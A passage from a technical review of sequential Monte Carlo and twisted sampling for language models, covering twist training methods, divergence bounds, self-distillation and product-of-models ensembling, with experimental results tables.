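An inaccurate but nonzero twist makes individual runs vary more without changing the average over many runs. If the twist is ten times too high for one partial text, the sampler makes about ten times too many copies of it. At the next step ψ(s) appears in the denominator, so each copy receives a weight ten times too low. The expected contribution is still correct, but the copies have taken places from better texts. If the twist is ten times too low, a text that should have had one copy survives in only about one run in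 ten, and then counts ten times as much. If the twist is zero for a partial text that could have ended well, the average can be wrong, since no later weight can bring that text back.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues' own training method is contrastive twist learning (CTL). It adjusts the parameters of the network that computes ψ to minimize

Σ KL(σₜ ‖ πₜ), summed over all lengths t

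where σₜ is the distribution of the first t tokens under the target. They chose this direction of the divergence because it penalizes a twist for missing partial texts that the target contains.

The gradient is simple. The logarithm of πₜ(s) is log p0(s) + log ψ(s) − log Zₜ, and only the last two terms depend on the network. The derivative of log Zₜ is the average derivative of log ψ under πₜ. Training therefore moves the parameters in the direction

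(average of ∇ log ψ(s) over s from σₜ) − (average of ∇ log ψ(s) over s from πₜ)

The first average raises the twist on positive samples, which are partial texts from the target, and the second lowers it on negative samples, which are partial texts sampled under the current twist. The two averages cancel once πₜ matches σₜ.

The trainer has to estimate both averages. For the negative samples, it draws partial texts from the base model or the twist-induced proposal and weights them by p0(s) · ψ(s) / q(s). Positive samples can come from rejection sampling if the base model produces suitable texts often enough. Otherwise, the trainer generates complete texts with the current sampler and weights them by the true potential φ. Cutting a complete text off after t tokens gives a positive sample for length t, so one text provides training data for every step.

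The true potential φ enters CTL only through the positive samples. At the start of training, the twist is close to 1 everywhere, so the sampler behaves like the base model. If φ is 1 for a rare kind of text and 0 for everything else, a whole batch may contain no text of that kind. All the positive weights are then zero, and the network learns nothing until the sampler happens to produce some.

### Regression and classification losses

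The soft Q-learning loss, borrowed from reinforcement learning, turns the recursion into a regression. It is the squared difference between log ψ(s) and log Σ p0(a | s) · ψ(sa), with the second quantity held fixed as the target while the first is updated. At the last token, the target is log φ. The training texts can come from any distribution. The disadvantage is that information about φ enters at the last token and spreads backwards one token at a time, so errors in late twists affect earlier ones.

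SIXO, which Lawson and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish partial texts of the target from partial texts of the base model. The log-odds of a perfect classifier are

log(σₜ(s) / p0(s)) = log ψ⋆(s) − log Z

so they give the optimal twist up to a constant. SIXO needs positive samples, like CTL, but its negative samples come directly from the base model and need no weights.

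FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired property. The base model completes the partial text, and the classifier that defines φ labels the finished text. If φ is a probability, the best prediction is ψ⋆(s). FUDGE needs no samples from the target distribution, but if the property is rare, nearly all the labels are close to zero. Related methods replace the classification loss with the squared difference between ψ(s) and φ.

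*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes the methods by the source of their errors. Soft Q-learning controls a local error, the mismatch between neighbouring steps. Methods like FUDGE fit the final potential directly, so their errors come from the limits of the network, the finite number of continuations and incomplete optimization.

### Training a policy instead

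Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of training a policy, the model that draws the tokens, to match the target distribution. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes KL(σ ‖ q) over complete texts, where σ is the target and q is the policy. When exact samples from the target are available, this is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on them. Otherwise, DPG draws texts from the policy and gives them importance weights.

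Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes the divergence in the other direction. For the potential exp(β · r(x)),

average reward − KL(q ‖ p0) / β = [log Z − KL(q ‖ σ)] / β

and since log Z is a constant, maximizing the left side means minimizing KL(q ‖ σ). PPO learns only from texts that its own policy produces, and it pays little for leaving out part of the target.

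Both kinds of policy generate a text with one draw per token and no particles. The probability that a policy gives each text is known, so importance weights can still correct the samples afterwards. Zhao and colleagues treat a trained policy as the special case of SMC without resampling.

### Bounds on log Z from both sides

Comparing these methods by KL divergence requires log Z. An ordinary run gives a lower bound, because the logarithm of its estimate averages less than log Z. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the particles. Each resampling step keeps one copy of this sample's text so far, with its remaining tokens fixed in advance, and fills the other N − 1 places as usual, possibly with more copies. The logarithm of the estimate from these runs averages more than log Z.

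With only one text and no resampling, both statements follow from the definition of the weight, w(x) = Z · σ(x) / q(x). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

average of log w(x) under q = log Z − KL(q ‖ σ)

average of log w(x) under σ = log Z + KL(σ ‖ q)

The same identity holds for entire runs with N particles. The estimate divided by Z equals the run's probability under the planted procedure divided by its probability under the ordinary one. The gaps between the two bounds and log Z are therefore the KL divergences between the distributions of runs under the two procedures, one in each direction. Selecting one text from a run discards information, which can't increase a KL divergence. So the lower bound's gap is at least KL(q ‖ σ) and the upper bound's gap is at least KL(σ ‖ q), where q is now the distribution of the selected text.

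In the two-token example, log Z is −1.386. With two texts, the token-by-token sampler's log estimates average −1.518 in ordinary runs, which is a lower bound on log Z, and −1.275 in planted runs, which is an upper bound. The bounds are 0.24 nats apart, but the two divergences of the selected text add up to only 0.14 nats. Both bounds converge to log Z as the number of texts grows.

The planted text must be an exact sample from the target. If it came from the sampler under test, both kinds of run would miss any region of the target that the sampler never visits. The bounds could then agree closely on a value of log Z that is much too low.

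Rejection sampling can supply exact samples if φ has a known maximum, but it may be slow. Simulation can also supply them for infilling, where the model has to write a passage that leads into a given continuation. If we sample 25 tokens from the base model and treat the last ten as the given continuation, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target for that continuation.

### A rare category of stories

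The first experiment used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. The target was the model's distribution over ten-token openings, restricted to those a separate classifier placed in a rare category with more than 99% confidence. Rejection sampling from the base model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Zhao and colleagues trained the twist with CTL for 5,000 updates, using batches of 1,000 texts and no exact positive samples.

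They then compared the bounds on log Z with and without resampling, averaging 20 runs for each setting. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying text. When the sampler drew tokens from the base model and resampled using the learned twist, the bounds met only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal produced tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer particles.

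With that proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt. The twist had already influenced every draw, so the weights added little information. This matches the calculation for the 20-pair chain, where a roughly correct twist left little for resampling to improve. The texts were also only ten tokens long, and small errors in a twist have more steps to accumulate in longer texts.

### Twists compared with trained policies

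The second set of experiments dropped resampling. On three tasks, it measured the divergence between the target and a single text drawn from either a twist-induced proposal or a trained policy.

The first task again used the rare category, but with texts of 20 tokens and with the classifier's probability as the potential instead of a threshold. The probability gives a usable training signal even if no text would pass a threshold. In the second task, GPT-2 Medium, an older general-purpose model with roughly 350 million parameters, had to continue "I bought this" with ten tokens that a classifier would recognize as part of a one-star review. The third was the infilling task with TinyStories, with results averaged over 2,000 continuations.

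The table gives the divergences in nats. In each pair of columns, the first is KL(q ‖ σ) and the second is KL(σ ‖ q).

| Method | Rare category, q ‖ σ | σ ‖ q | One-star review, q ‖ σ | σ ‖ q | Infilling, q ‖ σ | σ ‖ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL twist | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| SIXO twist | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
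| FUDGE twist | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.9 | 19.9 |
| DPG policy | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO policy | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

In the rare-category task, PPO did best in the direction it minimizes and CTL did best in the other. The differences between CTL and DPG were about as large as the confidence intervals. On reviews, CTL clearly did best in both directions. PPO's results varied considerably between the five training runs, with intervals of ±0.31 and ±0.20.

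The order reversed in infilling, where the divergence was 4.9 for DPG and 8.9 for CTL. Under the rule that importance sampling needs about exp(KL(σ ‖ q)) texts, DPG would need about 130 texts and CTL about 7,000, whereas a divergence of 0.47 requires only one or two. These figures are rough because the divergences are averages over many continuations, but they show that CTL's proposal was far from usable on its own.

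In one example, the given continuation began "others and make them feel safe". The DPG policy generated "Mia loved to help" just before it, while the CTL proposal generated "Mia liked to", which makes the combined sentence ungrammatical.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the exact target samples that infilling provides, which are all DPG needs. CTL also has to estimate its negative average separately for each continuation, which takes several samples. To keep memory use equal, they trained CTL on 25 continuations at a time with four negative samples each, and the other methods on 100 continuations at a time. SIXO, whose negative samples are exact, did somewhat better than CTL. In an easier version, with two generated tokens and one given token, DPG still led with 0.16 and 0.14 nats, compared with 0.47 and 0.25 for CTL.

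Another experiment varied only the quality of the positive samples. In the rare-category task, exact samples reduced DPG's KL(σ ‖ q) from 2.48 to 1.50 nats and CTL's from 3.22 to 2.68. On reviews, they reduced DPG's from 0.69 to 0.58, while CTL's rose from 0.60 to 0.64. The rare-category figures are higher than those in the table because this comparison stopped training earlier. Collecting exact samples is slow, so fewer updates fit into the same time.

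Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and CTL when they are not. The first claim is well supported, but the second rests mostly on the review task. On the rare-category task, CTL and DPG finished about level, and DPG was well ahead at the earlier stopping point even with approximate samples.

The comparison also leaves out ordinary fine-tuning. To give every method the same capacity, Zhao and colleagues had DPG and PPO learn an adjustment to the base model's log-probabilities, using the same architecture as the twists. They counted PPO's four gradient steps on each batch as one update and did not tune that number. A policy with all its parameters trainable, or a better-tuned PPO, might have done better.

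The divergences are fairly reliable. Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z from 500 samples per run and found the bounds on it generally tight. They used the same estimate for all methods in a task, so an error in it would shift every divergence in a column of the table equally and leave the order unchanged.

### When training a twist pays

All these experiments ran on a single graphics processor, and training took at most nine hours per method. Most of the time went into generating texts. Since rejection sampling requires no training and returns exact samples, it is reasonable to compare the number of texts it needs with the number used for training.

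The threshold experiment used about five million texts. If rejection sampling takes 200,000 attempts per success, five million attempts would yield about 25 exact samples, so anyone who needs more than a few dozen texts has reason to train the twist.

The version with the classifier's probability used about 205,000 texts. In a nearly identical task with the same base model, prompt and classifier, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) found that rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of attempts. At that rate, 205,000 attempts yield about 2,000 exact samples, so a user who needs only a few hundred would do better with rejection sampling. The break-even point is higher in both cases, because training also requires gradient computations and the trained sampler still has to generate its texts.

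The design of the twist network affects how much computation each text requires. Zhao and colleagues found that a single linear layer on top of the base model adds almost no computation but has too little capacity. A small three-layer network in the same position generally worked well and still added little computation. A separate transformer, which they used for the rare-category comparison and for infilling, roughly doubles the computation per token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which uses proposals trained with CTL, describes the same trade-off between limited capacity and two forward passes per token.

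A policy and a twist-induced proposal with the same architecture take the same compute per text, so the choice between them depends on which is closer to the target and on what happens if one text isn't accurate enough. In that case, a policy has to generate several complete texts and weight them at the end, whereas a twisted sampler can also resample during generation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, however, resampling made no difference once the proposal used the twist.

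### Self-distillation for sparse rewards

A learned twist is most useful when the desired texts are rare, which is also when it is hardest to train. Kim and colleagues address this difficulty in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They returned to TinyStories-33M, which despite its name has 107 million parameters in total, and raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power. The average classifier score under the target rose from 0.38 to 0.91, but the acceptance rate of rejection sampling fell from 0.99% to 0.06%, or about one text in 1,700.

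The method alternates between training a twist and training the base model. It first trains a twist with CTL and generates texts with the twisted sampler. It then trains the base model to imitate those texts, which makes the desired outcome less rare, and trains a new twist for the updated model. The procedure can repeat as often as needed.

Changing the base model would normally change the target as well. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues adjust the potential. If pₘ is the base model after m rounds, the new potential is

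φₘ(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / pₘ(x)

so that pₘ(x) · φₘ(x) is still p0(x) · φ(x). The weights therefore need the original model's probability for each finished text. Without this correction, every round would push the sampler further towards high scores and away from σ.

Training on resampled texts could also reduce variety, because such texts often share an opening. Kim and colleagues measured the similarity between generated texts along with their classifier scores. On both measures together, the samples moved closer to those of the target with each round, and the sampler needed fewer particles to reach a given score. With 50 particles, it also came closer to the target than the base model did when fine-tuned directly with direct preference optimization or group relative policy optimization, two common methods. The first learns from pairs of better and worse texts. The second is a form of reinforcement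 learning that scores each text relative to the rest of its batch.

The divergences are less encouraging. For the twist-induced proposal without resampling, KL(σ ‖ q) fell from 7.97 nats to 7.03 after the first round, then only to 7.02 after the second.

The rejection-sampling figures also allow a comparison with the unmodified base model, whose divergence from the target is

KL(σ ‖ p0) = average of log φ(x) under σ − log Z

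The acceptance rate is Z, so −log Z is about 7.4. With an average classifier score of 0.91, the first term is at most 10 × log 0.91, about −0.9. The base model is therefore at most about 6.5 nats from the target, closer than any of the three trained proposals. This means the proposals still missed parts of the target that the base model covers, unless the two sets of figures refer to texts of different lengths or the estimate of log Z was inaccurate. If so, the case for self-distillation depends on the scores and variety of the texts from the complete sampler.

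### Twists in work from 2026

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) also uses extra training to reduce the computation needed for sampling, but applies the idea to discrete diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Samplers for these models usually estimate the twist by averaging the exponentiated rewards of simulated completions. The paper trains a network with a contrastive loss to predict this average in a single pass, which saves the most time when the reward is slow to compute.

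*PosteriorBench* (2026) includes CTL among its methods for sampling from a target distribution. It estimates both averages in the gradient from the twisted model's own samples and notes that one can sample from the twisted model directly, without resampling, in which case the twist serves as a policy. The benchmark also implements GFlowNet fine-tuning, another method of training a policy, which stores the highest-reward responses found so far and reuses them in later updates. A rare success can therefore contribute to many updates, whereas the original form of CTL uses each batch once.

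Some current samplers do not learn their twists. *When are likely answers right?* (2026), which compares sampling methods for language models, lists learned twists as a direction for future work.

A twist trained on many prompts can also look accurate and still be useless for resampling, which only compares particles from the same prompt. *LatticeSMC* (2026) shows this with small sequence models of 4 million and 38 million parameters. The paper trained a regression network to predict future reward, using a penalty on repetition as one of its tests. Across prompts, the predictions fitted well, with a score of 0.90 for the smaller model. Among particles from the same prompt, their correlation with an oracle for the future reward was −0.04. The network had learned which prompts lead to high rewards, which does not help to rank particles from the same prompt.

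Part of the problem was noise in the training data. Each regression target was an average over four simulated continuations. Among particles for the same prompt, these targets varied by 2.9 nats, and simulation noise accounted for about 2 nats of that.

Zhao and colleagues could not have encountered this problem in the rare-category and review tasks, because each used a single prompt. CTL is also partly protected, because any part of log ψ that depends only on the prompt contributes equally to the positive and negative averages and cancels in the gradient. But CTL must still estimate the differences between particles from noisy weights, and doing so reliably takes many samples per prompt. In the infilling task, this requirement already limited CTL to 25 continuations per batch.

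## Sampling from the product of several language models

Training a twist takes thousands of updates, and a twist that must work across many prompts needs many samples per prompt. When the target is a product of existing language models, a sampler can skip this training because the models' probabilities provide a usable score for any partial text.

Products of language models have two common uses. One is to sample texts that are likely under two prompts or two models at once, as in the two-token example. The other is to combine models aligned to different goals, so that a developer can choose the balance between the goals at the time of use. Under certain conditions, this second kind of product is exactly the target distribution of training on all the goals together.

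### From a weighted sum of rewards to a product of models

Suppose a developer has a base model p0 and K rewards, say one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and trains a separate model on each. Model pᵢ maximizes

average of rᵢ(x) − KL(pᵢ ‖ p0) / β

with the same base model and the same β each time. The exact solution is the reward tilt from the first section, pᵢ(x) = p0(x) · exp(β · rᵢ(x)) / Zᵢ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

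β · rᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x) − log p0(x) + log Zᵢ

so anyone who has both the trained model and the base model can recover the reward up to a constant.

Now the developer wants the best model for the combined reward w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K, with positive weights and the same penalty. That optimum is proportional to p0(x) · exp(β · Σ wᵢrᵢ(x)). Substituting the rearranged formula for each reward turns this into

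p0(x)^(1 − Σwᵢ) · p₁(x)^w₁ · … · p_K(x)^w_K

times a constant. If the weights sum to one, the first factor disappears, which leaves

σ(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ · … · p_K(x)^w_K / Z

The formula contains neither the rewards nor the base model, and changing the balance between the goals requires new exponents but no retraining.

Without these assumptions, the formula changes. With two weights of 1, the target is p₁(x) · p₂(x) / p₀(x), because a plain product would count the base model twice. If the developer trained each model with its own setting βᵢ, the exponents become wᵢβ/βᵢ, which generally don't sum to one. If the models started from different base models, one has to divide each model's probability by that of its own base model.

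Real training also stops short of the optimum. But any trained model that gives nonzero probability to the same texts as the base model is optimal for some reward, namely log(pᵢ(x) / p0(x)) / β. The product of such models is therefore optimal for the weighted sum of the rewards they have in effect learned. A better sampler cannot correct any difference between these rewards and the ones the developer intended.

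The weights are hard to interpret because rewards have no natural unit, so two rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward within the current batch of candidate texts, which makes the weights independent of the rewards' scales. It steers one frozen model with external reward models rather than combining separately aligned language models.

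### Multi-objective decoding and its guarantee

Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, proposed a training-free method called multi-objective decoding (MOD) for combining aligned models. It multiplies next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole texts:

q(a | s) is proportional to p₁(a | s)^w₁ · … · p_K(a | s)^w_K

Generating each token takes one forward pass through each model. The sampler uses the same exponents as the exact formula but normalizes at every step, so it samples from a token-by-token product and has the usual local-normalization bias.

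The theory behind MOD concerns the distribution over complete responses and covers penalties from the family of f-divergences, which includes the KL divergence. Shi and colleagues note that their analysis is mainly tabular, meaning that it treats the probability of every response as freely adjustable and leaves out the approximation errors of real networks. They also acknowledge that decoding token by token from a distribution over whole responses may reduce performance, and suggest that energy-based methods could help. The guarantee therefore supports the product as a target for exactly optimal models, but does not cover the texts that the token-level rule produces.

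How far the two can differ follows from the soft value function. Let Vᵢ(s) be the soft value of partial text s for reward i. The exact next-token rule for model i is then

pᵢ(a | s) = p0(a | s) · exp(β · [Vᵢ(sa) − Vᵢ(s)])

and MOD's weighted product of these rules draws tokens in proportion to

p0(a | s) · exp(β · Σ wᵢVᵢ(sa))

The correct rule replaces Σ wᵢVᵢ(sa) with V(sa), the soft value of the combined reward. By Hölder's inequality, V(s) is never larger than Σ wᵢVᵢ(s). The two are equal only if the rewards differ from each other by constants across all completions of s.

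MOD thus overrates partial texts from which each goal can be achieved separately but not all of them together. Suppose that after a certain opening, one model gives high probability to a detailed answer and the other to a refusal. The opening scores well under both models, but no single continuation does, and MOD cannot account for this.

The size of the error has a simple form. Define the overlap of the models after s as

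O(s) = Σ p₁(c | s)^w₁ · … · p_K(c | s)^w_K, summed over all completions c

O(s) lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only if all the models assign the same probabilities to continuations of s. MOD overweights token a by a factor of 1/O(sa) before normalization. This holds for any product whose exponents sum to one, whether or not the models come from reward training.

Exponents that sum to one also make the bias smaller than in a plain product. In the two-token example with exponents of one half, O is 0.6 after a and 1 after b, so 37.5% of the target's texts begin with a. The token-by-token sampler still starts 50% of its texts with a, but its divergence from the target is 0.03 nats, compared with 0.26 for the plain product.

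### Prefix probabilities as an untrained twist

Chan and colleagues correct the token-level rule with SMC, for products and for other ways of combining models. Their score for a partial text starts from each model's prefix probability pᵢ(s). The sampler already has it, as the product of the next-token probabilities so far. Chan and colleagues then combine the prefix probabilities with the same function f that the target applies to complete texts:

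shaping function of s = f(p₁(s), …, p_K(s))

This replaces p0(s) · ψ(s) in twisted SMC and requires no training. For a product, the true total over all completions is the shaping function multiplied by O(s). The shaping function therefore reflects all disagreement between the models up to s, but it equals the true total only if they agree from then on.

If the sampler draws each token in proportion to the shaping function of the extended text, it draws from the MOD rule, and the incremental weight is

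wₜ = Σ p₁(a | s)^w₁ · … · p_K(a | s)^w_K, summed over all tokens a

This is the local normalizer. When the exponents sum to 1, it never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 only if all the models have the same next-token distribution.

A user of MOD can apply the same quantity as a diagnostic without running SMC. The token-level sampler's divergence from the target is log Z minus the average of log Λ(x), where Λ(x) is the product of the local normalizers along a text. Since Z can't exceed 1 here, log Z is at most zero, and therefore

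KL(q ‖ σ) ≤ −(average of log Λ(x) under q)

Ordinary runs provide every term on the right-hand side. The bound can be loose. In the two-token example with exponents of one half, the bound is 0.26 nats, while the true divergence is 0.03 nats. But if the bound is small, the token-level product needs no correction.

The shaping function must not be zero for a partial text that could still be completed into one with a positive target score. Weighted products, averages, minima and maxima all satisfy this condition. Contrastive combinations such as (p₁(x) − p₂(x))² may violate it, because two models can give an opening the same probability and still differ on the finished text. Adding a small positive constant to the shaping function fixes this, though it may increase the variance of the weights.

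### Why a product can be more accurate than an average

The usual way to combine language models during generation is to average their next-token probabilities. For whole texts, the corresponding target is the mixture Σ wᵢpᵢ(x). We can sample from it exactly, without SMC, by picking a model at random according to the weights and using it to generate the whole text. The mixture's accuracy is therefore the weighted average of the models' accuracies, so it can't exceed the best model's accuracy. Averaging next-token probabilities samples from a somewhat different distribution, but Chan and colleagues saw a similar limit in their experiments.

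If two prompts lead to the same right answers but different mistakes, multiplying the probabilities they give suppresses the mistakes that only one of them makes. Chan and colleagues show that the weighted product of the models' distributions pᵢ is the distribution q that minimizes Σ wᵢ KL(q ‖ pᵢ), while the mixture minimizes Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ q). The product excludes any text that at least one model rules out, because including it would make the first sum infinite. The mixture includes every text that at least one model can produce, since the second sum would be infinite if q left one out. In this respect, the minimum of the probabilities behaves like the product, and the maximum behaves like the mixture.

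A plain product of two identical copies of a model's distribution sharpens it. When the exponents sum to one, combining a prompt with itself leaves the distribution unchanged, so a gain from combining two different prompts does not come from this sharpening.

### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues illustrated the difference between token-level and text-level products by adapting a test from Lew and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that are likely after both. They generated 200 completions with a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial texts at each step. They then scored each completion with the token-level product and with the product of the two complete-text probabilities, normalizing the latter over the 200 completions.

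Under both products, the search results tended to suit both prompts. "James Baldwin." is a likely answer only for the author prompt, so its probability under the ensemble is low. Compared with the text-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Generic words such as "a" and "my" are fairly likely after either prompt, so the token-level product gives them too much probability early on.

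As a check, the same model scored the completions after a single prompt that states the condition directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the text-level product. Their correlation with the token-level product was 0.090, which is not significantly different from zero.

The contrast is strong, but the test used one small model and one pair of prompts. It compared two ways of scoring a fixed set of completions and did not run SMC, so it supports using the text-level product as a target but does not show that a sampler can approximate it.

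The beam search also affects the correlations. It ranked partial texts by their token-level score, so all 200 completions score fairly well on it. Restricting a variable to a narrow range tends to lower its correlation with other variables, so 0.090 may understate the token-level product's usefulness. The 0.958 figure may be partly due to short or common phrases, which tend to be likely after all three prompts.

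### Accuracy on structured tasks

Chan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4, three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on writing JSON documents that follow a given schema, sorting words alphabetically, and translating questions into SQL queries. They mostly combined two prompts for the same model. For word sorting, one prompt explains alphabetical order in detail, and the other gives a shorter instruction and a worked example.

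Accuracy here is the share of the particles' total weight on correct outputs. It estimates how often a single draw from the ensemble is correct. Both prompts had the same exponent, and the sampler used ten particles.

On word sorting with Llama, the SMC product reached 41.2% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for the better of the two prompts. This 4.1-point gain combines the benefit of multiplying the prompts with the benefit of sampling more accurately from their product. Comparing the SMC product with the token-level product isolates the second benefit. On word sorting with Phi, accuracy was 26.2% (±1.6) for the token-level product and 28.5% (±1.1) for the SMC product. The 95% confidence intervals over five random seeds overlap slightly.

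An earlier version of the paper reports less favourable results for SMC. It compares the best token-level ensemble with the best SMC ensemble across several combination rules, using 100 problems per task. The table gives accuracies in percent for two of the three tasks.

| Task and model | Better single prompt | Best token-level ensemble | Best SMC ensemble, 10 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, Qwen | 95.6 | 96.4 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.2 |
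| JSON, Phi | 83.5 | 87.2 ± 4.4 | 87.4 ± 0.3 |
| JSON, Llama | 86.3 | 88.6 ± 4.4 | 88.9 ± 1.1 |
| Word sorting, Qwen | 13.9 | 15.0 ± 2.3 | 15.3 ± 2.0 |
| Word sorting, Phi | 27.7 | 27.2 ± 5.1 | 28.2 ± 1.1 |
| Word sorting, Llama | 38.6 | 45.0 ± 2.9 | 42.3 ± 0.9 |

SMC scored higher in four rows, by at most one point, and lower in two. On SQL with Qwen, both kinds of ensemble did worse than the better prompt alone. The comparison slightly favours the token-level column, because its results are noisier and picking the best of several inflates noisier results more. Even so, token-level ensembling gave most of the improvement over a single prompt without SMC's correction.

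The intervals reflect only the randomness of sampling on a fixed set of problems. A different set of 100 problems could shift the accuracies by several points.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether closer approximation to the product is associated with higher accuracy. For each problem, they correlated accuracy with the average log estimate of Z, which is higher when the sampler is closer to its target. In the earlier version, the rank correlations for the product were positive for all three models and tasks, ranging from 0.03 to 0.31. All but one were below 0.3, so the relationship is real in several settings but weak. The correlations for the mixture were close to zero, as expected if a better approximation only brings its accuracy closer to the average of the prompts.

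Combining two prompts helped most on problems that the model solved some of the time with each. If one prompt nearly always succeeds, adding the other improves accuracy little, and if both nearly always fail, sampling from their product usually fails too. Qwen's success rates were more often near 0% or 100% than Llama's, which may explain its smaller gains. When the minimum was used instead of the product, adding a third prompt or more further improved accuracy for Llama and Phi but reduced Qwen's accuracy on word sorting and SQL.

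### Multiple-choice questions

The current version of the paper adds two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). Chan and colleagues report that both products and better approximations help on every task except MMLU.

The models had to reply with the exact text of the correct option. Since the prompt lists the four options, the first few tokens often settle which one the model will choose, so token-level and text-level products can't differ much. That would explain why a better approximation did not help. Ensembling itself also gave no benefit, probably for a different reason. The two MMLU prompts present the same question in different formats with the same kind of instructions, so they may lead to mostly the same mistakes.

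### Weights without resampling

SMC adds weights and resampling to the token-level product. Chan and colleagues separated their effects by varying the effective sample size threshold below which the sampler resamples. They used the minimum of the two prompts' probabilities instead of the product. At a threshold of zero the sampler never resamples, and at 0.9 it resamples whenever the effective sample size drops below 90% of the number of particles.

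| Task | Model | Never resampling | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Llama | 43.0 | 43.2 |
| Word sorting | Qwen | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Word sorting | Phi | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| SQL | Llama | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| SQL | Qwen | 56.2 | 56.4 |
| SQL | Phi | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| JSON | Llama | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| JSON | Qwen | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| JSON | Phi | 88.3 | 88.3 |

Across all the thresholds tested, accuracy for the same task and model varied by at most 0.8 points, which is within the confidence intervals. They conclude that the improvement over token-level ensembling comes mainly from the weights. The results at thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 are often identical to the first decimal place, which suggests that the effective sample size seldom fell below six. If so, the weights were fairly even and there was little need to copy or discard samples.

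For tasks like these, a user could therefore replace SMC with ten independent runs of the token-level product and choose one text with probability proportional to its importance weight. The ablation doesn't cover longer texts or models that disagree more, where the weights would be less even. It also doesn't establish whether the product behaves exactly like the minimum, although the two gave similar accuracies in the earlier version.

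### Models with different tokenizers

A model uses the same vocabulary for every prompt, and separately aligned versions of the same base model also share a vocabulary, so their next-token probabilities can be multiplied directly. Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. One model may treat "physicist" as a single token and another as two, so there are no matching next-token probabilities to multiply. Earlier methods for combining such models merged the vocabularies or mapped their outputs into a shared space, and then mostly averaged the probabilities.

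Chan and colleagues convert every model to a distribution over bytes, the units in which computers store text, each with 256 possible values. The probability of a byte string is the total probability of all token sequences that decode to it. There may be many such sequences, because the model can produce a text from tokens other than those in the tokenizer's one standard split.

To find each model's next-byte probability, the sampler adds up the probabilities of all token sequences consistent with the bytes so far, including those whose last token is incomplete. It can then multiply the models' next-byte probabilities and calculate weights as before. The sequence is longer in bytes, since most tokens consist of several, and each step takes more computation.

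The earlier version includes ensembles of two different models given the same prompt. On word sorting, Phi and Llama together reached 41.1% (±1.0), compared with 38.6% (±1.5) for Llama alone. On SQL, Qwen and Llama reached 55.5% (±1.1), compared with 53.6% (±1.0) for Qwen alone. On JSON, however, the best pair reached 92.6%, below the 95.6% for Qwen alone. Adding a weaker model can therefore help, but it can also reduce accuracy when the stronger model is already nearly always right.

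Converting to bytes can reduce accuracy. When both prompts went to Llama, which made conversion unnecessary, the best byte-level ensemble sorted 34.0% of the word lists correctly, while the best token-level SMC ensemble sorted 42.3%, both with ten particles. Byte-level sampling takes more steps per text, so ten particles may approximate the target less well. The byte-level models also rely on pruning to keep the number of token sequences manageable.

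### Running time

Chan and colleagues measured the time per JSON document. The figures for Llama, in seconds, are:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.33 |
| Token-level ensemble | 1.93 |
| SMC, 10 particles | 4.62 |
| SMC, 75 particles | 19.54 |

Sampling with 10 particles took 14 times as long as ordinary generation but only 2.4 times as long as the token-level ensemble, because a graphics processor can handle several particles at once. Sampling with 75 particles took about 4.2 times as long as with 10. Byte-level sampling took 76 to 155 seconds per document, far longer than token-level sampling with 75 particles.

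These ratios depend heavily on the implementation and hardware. In the earlier version, SMC with Llama took 15.24 seconds with ten particles and 104.30 seconds with 75, while the token-level ensemble took 2.34 seconds. SMC with ten particles therefore took 6.5 times as long as the token-level ensemble, instead of 2.4 times.

Using more than a few dozen particles has little benefit on these tasks, because the approximation barely improved beyond about 10 to 25. Even ten may not be worth the compute, depending on the alternatives. In the time one SMC run takes with Llama, a user could generate 14 ordinary outputs from the better prompt, then take a vote among them or pick one with a separate scoring model. Chan and colleagues leave best-of-n and similar methods out of their comparison because they consider them complementary to ensembling. The accuracy gains are therefore measured against a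 single draw, and don't show that SMC is the best use of the additional compute.

### What a learned twist could add

The shaping function leaves out O(s), the overlap between the models' continuations. A twist that learned O(s) would lower the score of an opening that leads to disagreement between the models before that disagreement appears.

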